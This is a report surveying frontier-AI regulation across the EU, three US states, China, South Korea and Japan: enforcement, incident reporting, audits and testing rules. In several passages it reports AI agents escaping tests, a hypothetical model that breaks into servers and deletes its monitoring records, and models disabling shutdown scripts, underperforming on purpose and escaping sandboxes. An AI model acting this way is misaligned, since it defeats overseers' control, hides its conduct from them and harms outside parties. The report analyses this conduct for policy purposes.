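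Mondaq describes two separate sets of letters. One set, with questions about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The other, with questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission has not said how many companies received the second set, so most of the companies contacted may not have been asked about dangerous models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

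On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers it was "high time" to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission has not ordered a recall since.

By October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's agent incidents. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin had not independently confirmed the report. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved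 and whether any had happened in Europe. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Even if proceedings open soon, a fine would probably take months, because the Commission must first prepare its findings and hear the companies' answers.

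Besides what developers tell it, the AI Office can receive reports from their staff and contractors, who can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. A company that builds products on someone else's model can also complain if it suspects the developer has broken the rules. The office has not published any results from either channel.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Frontier developers replace their models quickly, which limits the effect of this grace period. GPT-5 came out a few days after the cut-off, and the models in this summer's incidents are newer still.

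### Do the rules cover a company's own tests?

The incidents under discussion happened during testing, and the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have therefore questioned how far the Commission's powers reach.

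Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the law does not apply to the testing phase and leaves Europeans "unprotected". But Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, republished by The New Indian Express).

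The answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale in Europe. If it was, its developer had duties under Article 55, which explicitly covers risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is a much bigger obstacle for a prototype that no customer has used.

The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means planned trials outside a laboratory. It is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes such a trial if an agent gets out by accident, and the courts may have to decide. In the meantime, the Commission could use the code to put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, since both promised to keep risks acceptable during development.

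The four lawmakers also regret that the EU dropped its planned AI liability rules, which would have made it easier for victims to claim damages. A fine under the Act would not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into.

### Is the AI Office too small and too slow?

In June Virkkunen said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. At the end of July Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. AFP later put the total at around 125. These figures are hard to reconcile, possibly because they count different groups of staff. By any of these counts, though, the office has few safety specialists to read developers' reports, investigate incidents and test highly complex software.

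Benifei says the office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks. He wants it to have political backing, operational independence and more technical experts. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also thinks the office needs far more people and expertise.

The office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the office's lead scientific adviser.

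If a simple majority agrees, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model on its own initiative. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model or designate it as having systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. There is no public record of an alert. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate models, but most have other jobs, so they cannot replace permanent staff.

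Virkkunen defends the slow start by saying that enforcement always begins with information requests and that formal investigations can follow. The office also tried to help companies comply before August. Mätzler, whose firm dealt with the office on behalf of several developers, found its approach very cooperative. Officials quoted by Euronext on 31 July said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The companies might have shared less if the regulator had started with threats.

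The Commission's experience since then also shows how little it can learn from cooperation alone. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, a problem that more letters from the Commission can't solve.

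Political pressure may be another reason for caution. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Europe also depends on these developers' willingness to offer it their models. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had restricted. A European official told AFP that this could happen again.

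Four months is not long for a new regulator to spend asking questions, and the Commission would struggle to defend penalties it imposed before establishing what happened. But it can test a model for systemic risk without opening formal proceedings or even suspecting a breach of the Act. The companies' November replies are a good reason to start, because testers with access to the weights could check some of the claims in them. Testing needs engineers, so the shortage of staff is likely to do the most damage here.

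## What do California, New York and Illinois require of developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The states can fine developers that break these rules, but unlike the European Commission, their officials cannot use these laws to demand a model's weights or stop its release. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard instead, but Congress has not passed one.

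### Who has to comply

New York and Illinois took their main definitions from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model can face extra duties in Europe and still fall outside the state laws.

Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers, including well-funded start-ups with little revenue, must still report incidents but don't face fines for failing to do so.

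The laws do not exempt open-weight models. New York's covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law applies. A Chinese developer whose model New Yorkers use could therefore have to comply, though the state might struggle to collect a fine.

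From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions.

### What they must publish and file

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

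The framework must explain how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased weights and handles incidents. It must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company. Each company sets its own thresholds, which is also the main weakness of Europe's Code of Practice. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so companies have good reason to promise little. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

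With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough. Developers can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

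Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, when it is unclear how far Europe's powers reach. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. New York's officials have to agree to the change, according to the final text of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

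New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that registration in New York would begin in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The state has since opened a portal, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

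Registration is the closest these laws come to a licence, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement's required contents are mostly names, addresses and major owners, so registration would be a poor way to keep out a dangerous model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
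| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Large developers publish | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Same | Same |
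| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
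| Registration | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| First public summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

Only the state attorneys general can sue for these fines, which are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, and the EU could fine it up to 200 times as much. Repeated violations could cost more because state fines apply to each one, but a large developer would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a lawsuit.

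### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model for ordinary programming. The model breaks into another firm's servers, then deletes the records that the developer's staff use to monitor it. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $2 million. An automatic alarm goes off at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027. By 9 am on Wednesday, staff have enough evidence to believe that the model hid its activity from them. A formal review confirms this at 9 am on Monday 8 March.

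The break-in alone probably would not count as a "critical safety incident" in any of the three states. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The deleted records matter more, because the laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

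This model did deceive its developer during ordinary work. Whether it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first. If it decides that the incident counts, the deadlines are:

- **California:** 15 days after "discovering" the incident, which the law does not define. If discovery happened on Wednesday, the report is due by 18 March. If it happened when the review finished, the company has until 23 March.
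- **New York:** 9 am on Saturday 6 March, which is 72 hours after staff had grounds for a reasonable belief. The law also mentions 72 hours from a formal determination, so a company might claim it had until 11 March. That reading seems weak, since it would let any company delay its report by delaying its review.
- **Illinois:** also 9 am on Saturday 6 March. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mentions only reasonable belief, so waiting for the review would not help.

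If the servers belonged to a hospital and the incident put patients in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Officials in each state can pass the report to other government bodies, including federal ones, but do not have to. Members of the public cannot get it through freedom-of-information requests. The incident would appear only in anonymous totals, in January 2028 in California and New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. The three acts do not require the developer to warn the firm whose servers the model broke into, although other laws might.

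Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid and keeps useful details from attackers. But an annual total will arrive too late to help another developer whose model is doing the same thing.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule, which covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Under that rule, the break-in might have counted even if the model had deleted nothing. Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original rule would have been more useful, because incident reporting is meant to reveal problems before they kill anyone.

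If a developer doesn't report an incident, the state may learn of it only from an employee. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing staff responsible for managing these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's law does not protect outside evaluators, who may be the first to notice a problem. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

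### Who will check the developers?

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But it can make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copies.

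Illinois requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This is a clear improvement on the White House Accord, which does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. But the audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the rules and its own framework, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance even if the framework allows far too much risk.

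The quality of the audits will also depend on the auditors, and in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about them. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 lets an auditor apply to become an "independent verification organization", which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether the companies they assess have control over them. Auditors can charge market rates, but the fee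 can't depend on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example if it misled the state or had poor cybersecurity. Recognised organisations will report each year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary. One incentive is that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature dropped the commission.

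Illinois requires auditors to be competent, but its act has no approval scheme like California's. California's criteria for approving auditors could help, but they aren't due until the day Illinois's audit requirement starts, so the first Illinois audits may have to rely on firms that no state has vetted.

### Enforcement so far

California has not published a count of the incidents that developers have reported to it since January 2026. The individual reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day. Until then, outsiders can check what developers publish, but they would learn of an unreported incident mainly through a lawsuit,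 a leak or the developer's admission.

New York and Illinois cannot yet penalise anyone for breaking the new reporting rules, but New York has started to build an enforcement staff. In September Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as DIGIT's first full-time employee, with more to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

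New York is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The centre could give the state some of the technical expertise it would otherwise lack. But the RAISE Act's transparency duties do not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so it will probably need their cooperation, as AISI and CAISI do.

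### The conflict with Washington

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wanted to avoid "50 discordant" state standards. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026 despite the administration's strong opposition.

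An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called pre-emption, and courts can strike them down. Trump's order therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, for example for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. The three frontier laws look hard to challenge, because they mostly require disclosure and there is no federal statute on frontier models for them to conflict with. Developers might argue that compulsory risk reports violate their freedom of speech, but courts often let governments require companies to disclose facts.

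Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

There is a reasonable case for one national rule. Developers sell the same model across the country, and each new state law can add another deadline, register or audit. Federal agencies have classified information and experienced testers, while the states are only starting to hire. Three state offices may receive separate reports of the same incident, but the acts do not require them to tell CAISI, which may understand the incident better.

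The burden of these three laws looks modest, though. A developer that reports within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and one framework could probably satisfy all three states. The complaint applies more strongly to state AI laws as a whole, which include separate rules on subjects such as companion chatbots and children's safety.

Supporters of the state laws argue mainly that nobody else is acting. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the states are creating a national framework in practice. That seems right, since any framework a developer publishes to comply with California's law is available to everyone.

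California and New York can let developers follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of state ones if the federal standards are at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports. For Illinois, the federal rule would also have to require independent audits. A national law on those terms would be better than three state laws, because one well-staffed agency could compare incidents across the industry. A national law that cancelled the state rules without similar replacements would leave American developers with little more than voluntary commitments.

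The November 2026 elections made that second outcome less likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to be at the top of the agenda in January, with much more state and federal legislation. The new majorities can block a bill that only overrides state laws, and Trump can veto a strict national law. If neither side compromises, the state laws will stay in force unless a court blocks them, and they may become stricter. Hochul is considering whether to require emergency shut-off mechanisms for models that get out of control.

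WilmerHale also advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell state attorneys general. This could matter for the White House Accord, which the federal government has no clear way to enforce. All three state laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely told the public that it was following the Accord, a state attorney general might be able to sue.

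## What do China, South Korea and Japan require?

China, unlike the United States, Britain and the EU, makes companies test and register most public AI chatbots before launch. The tests mainly check whether a model produces forbidden content, and the official list of risks does not explicitly include hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. Chinese officials have described those dangers in growing detail since 2024, but mostly in documents that companies don't have to follow. A South Korean law has set safety duties for very large models since January 2026, but the government has postponed fines for at least a year. Japan's AI law has no penalties.

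### Who makes the rules in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content, registers AI services and can order companies to suspend them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises telecoms and electronic devices, including phones with built-in AI agents. A committee called TC260 writes cybersecurity standards and, under the CAC's guidance, the country's main document on AI risks.

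It can be hard to tell which Chinese documents are binding. A standard with a "GB/T" number is officially only a recommendation, but the technology site ITHome explains in *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026) that it becomes binding in practice once a regulation cites it.

### Getting a chatbot registered

The registration system rests on the CAC's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which takes in most public chatbots. TC260's standard GB/T 45654 explains how to assess such a service. The procedure works roughly like this:

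1. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, compiles at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden content, and assesses its service.
2. It submits the assessment report when it applies to register, a step already described in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of an earlier TC260 document.
3. The CAC's provincial office examines the application and can test the service itself. The CAC in Beijing then decides whether to register it.
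4. After launch, the company keeps the questions and keywords up to date, and assesses the service again after any important change to the model.

By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. It can also delay a whole industry. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

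### What the tests examine

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Its suggested method sets a minimum number of questions for each, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) (CSET is the Georgetown University research centre where Jessica Ji works):

| Category | Types of risk | Minimum questions per type | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
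| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The first two categories account for 850 of these 1,130 questions, or 75%. The company can choose how to spread the remaining 870 questions it needs to reach 2,000.

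There is no minimum number of questions on hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. A company could test for some of these dangers under broad headings such as "endangering national security" or content prohibited by other laws, but its question bank could meet every minimum without covering them.

For a model to pass, at least 90% of its sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The rule applies to the model's raw output, before any separate filter removes bad answers. A 90% threshold is a reasonable way to check whether a chatbot often insults people, but a poor way to test for rare and very dangerous answers. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions ask for help with a biological weapon. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 50 and safe answers to the rest would score 97.5% and pass.

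Question-and-answer tests also can't show what an agent will do over a long task. AISI's hacking tests give a model tools and a network to attack, and TC260's question banks include nothing similar.

For security, the standard requires companies to look for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let an attacker control a model, and to keep the computers they use for training separate from those that serve customers. These rules protect the service from attackers, but they don't require companies to assess how much the model could help someone attack others.

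Companies also need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and history. Testing the model on these questions makes it harder for a company to pass by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether. CSET notes that such instructions are specific to China's censored internet, while other risks in the standard, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are familiar everywhere. It also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

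### Warnings about loss of control

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers much more dangerous possibilities. The first version, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second came out on 15 September 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025). It added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, also noted that it addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the spread of open-weight models. The Communist Party's concern with online content had not weakened.

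TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year later, relies more on past events. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, did badly on purpose in tests, or broke out of a test and into real systems. It also says that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether this could outrun their ability to predict and control it. Although most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, the framework openly acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers cannot repair every copy.

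The framework is not mandatory, so a company can't be punished just for ignoring it. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. It could therefore affect companies before it becomes law.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI mostly sets goals for the state. It directs the government to support research and computing infrastructure, develop ethical rules, and improve risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities developers must test for or when they must delay a release.

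China's nearest equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network rather than a single testing institute. Chinese research institutions launched it in February 2025, and its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact but has no legal power over developers.

### New rules for agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and China's economic planning agency issued a joint policy on agents. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final decision. In sensitive fields such as healthcare and public safety, agents will face mandatory standards, registration and recalls, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Despite that title, the policy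 consists of guidelines, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. It also sets a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, so the same officials are responsible for both spreading and controlling the technology.

In July China's government approved work on a mandatory national standard for the basic safety of AI agents. The CAC is in charge, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is among the lead drafters. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) reports that the standard is meant to turn broad safety principles into requirements that testers can check, and to provide a legal basis for deciding which products may enter the market. The standard covers agents offered to the public, so it seems to exclude developers' internal agents, though several of this year's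 incidents began in developers' own tests.

Seven other standards, published in June, deal with how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. According to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026), they are supposed to make agents traceable. Traceability would help investigators find out whose agent caused harm, but would do little to prevent the harm.

MIIT has gone further with phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents. These must pass tests before connecting to the telecoms network. Before sending an agent upgrade to devices already in use, a company must give the ministry a plan that states when the upgrade will happen, how many users it will affect and how their data will be protected. The company then reports the results, and experts assess them before it can formally offer the upgraded service, according to the technology site Yesky in *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026).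 The ministry seems mostly concerned with fraud, permissions and personal data, but checking upgrades is sensible because a single test can go out of date.

On 4 November, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, a state research academy and others launched a voluntary pact to monitor AI agents and cut them off if they behave abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July. They require security assessments and algorithm registration, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

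### Export controls on models

China's most direct proposal on dangerous capabilities is a draft export rule. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

Companies would also need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a frontier model. A model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

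- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had exceeded the second threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, so a compute threshold alone would miss their best models. A developer could still avoid the second threshold by building a model just below it.

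The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, while those on hacking are mainly meant to protect state security. That seems right, because the ability to escape a sandbox might make a model dangerous, but a high ranking or parameter count does not.

The draft would do little to slow the spread of open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government plans simplified procedures such as automatic licences for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Export rules also don't protect anyone from a dangerous model that stays in China. For now, companies only have to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand, a requirement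 that took effect immediately.

| Chinese measure | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registration of public generative AI services | Binding |
| Standard GB/T 45654 on testing those services | Officially a recommendation, but used for registration |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but its AI article mostly sets goals for the state |
| Rules on human-like services | Binding |
| MIIT notice on devices with built-in agents | Issued, with tests and reports for companies |
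| Registration of listed technology exports | Binding |
| Export bans and licences for advanced AI | Draft |
| Safety standard for public agents | Being written, and will be mandatory |
| May policy on agents | Guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| Industry pact on agents | Voluntary |

China may introduce more AI laws. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said that it was speeding up legislation and would write safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. He also said that developers should be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reported that China's five-year plan to 2030 also includes a broader AI law.

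### Is China stricter than the West?

China controls the public launch of chatbots more strictly than the United States or the European Union. A Chinese company needs the CAC's approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the delays of 2023 show that companies take this requirement seriously. An American company can normally release a model without approval, although the ban on Anthropic's models showed that the government may step in afterwards. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but developers don't need its permission to launch.

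But this control mostly targets what chatbots say. The question quotas are the best evidence of this, because they show what companies must prepare for to register. Newer documents have similar priorities. In November 2026 China's data agency proposed barring AI companies from producing output that conflicts with mainstream values, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). A state-led safety benchmark for large models is meant to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

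The Chinese government has shown concern about catastrophic risk. Three versions of the framework have discussed loss of control, and Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned in September about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. But the most relevant Chinese documents are guidance or drafts, and the binding registration system tests for other things. For example, researchers said that Kimi K3 got around a sandbox in one of AISI's tests in August, and a bank of questions about forbidden content would not have revealed that behaviour.

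China could probably fix this more easily than Western governments could, because the CAC's registration process can already hold back a product, and the CAC could add hacking and biological tests to it. AISI, by contrast, has good tests of hacking ability but no power to stop a release. Chinese authorities may already run such tests in private, but there is little public evidence that they do.

Better tests would still leave a gap because the Interim Measures exempt research and development on systems that a company does not offer to the public. An agent could therefore escape from a Chinese laboratory long before its developer had to register anything.

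### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, transparency about generative AI, and the safety of high-performance systems. Officials described the safety rules for high-performance systems as a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. However, the EU's duties for models with systemic risk began to apply earlier, in August 2025.

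South Korea's safety duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. GPT-6 Astra used about that much compute, according to Colville, but the largest Chinese models used far less. The threshold therefore leaves out models like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone in South Korea can download.

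The ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct violations. Companies that refuse an inspection or disobey an order can be fined, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000 (Park, 2026), which is a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

For at least the first year, the ministry won't normally impose fines. The grace period also covers fact-finding investigations, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). The pause on investigations is the more serious concession, because an investigation could give officials useful information even if it didn't lead to a fine. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

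There is a reasonable case for some delay, because companies had little time to study the detailed rules. The government finalised the decree and five guidelines only when the law took effect, according to Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. The law may also affect behaviour without fines. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check that they comply before they launch AI products in South Korea. Even so, a developer that neglected its safety duties in 2026 ran very little legal risk.

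South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, and the act now gives it a legal basis. It studies AI risks and develops ways to evaluate them, but only the ministry can give orders. If the ministry starts enforcing the safety duties in 2027, it will need the institute's expertise to judge whether companies' risk reports are adequate.

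### Japan

Japan relies almost entirely on cooperation. Its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote research and the use of AI. The law requires companies to cooperate with government measures. Officials can look into cases where AI has violated people's rights and give guidance or advice, but the law has no fines, compute threshold or registration system. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply to AI companies.

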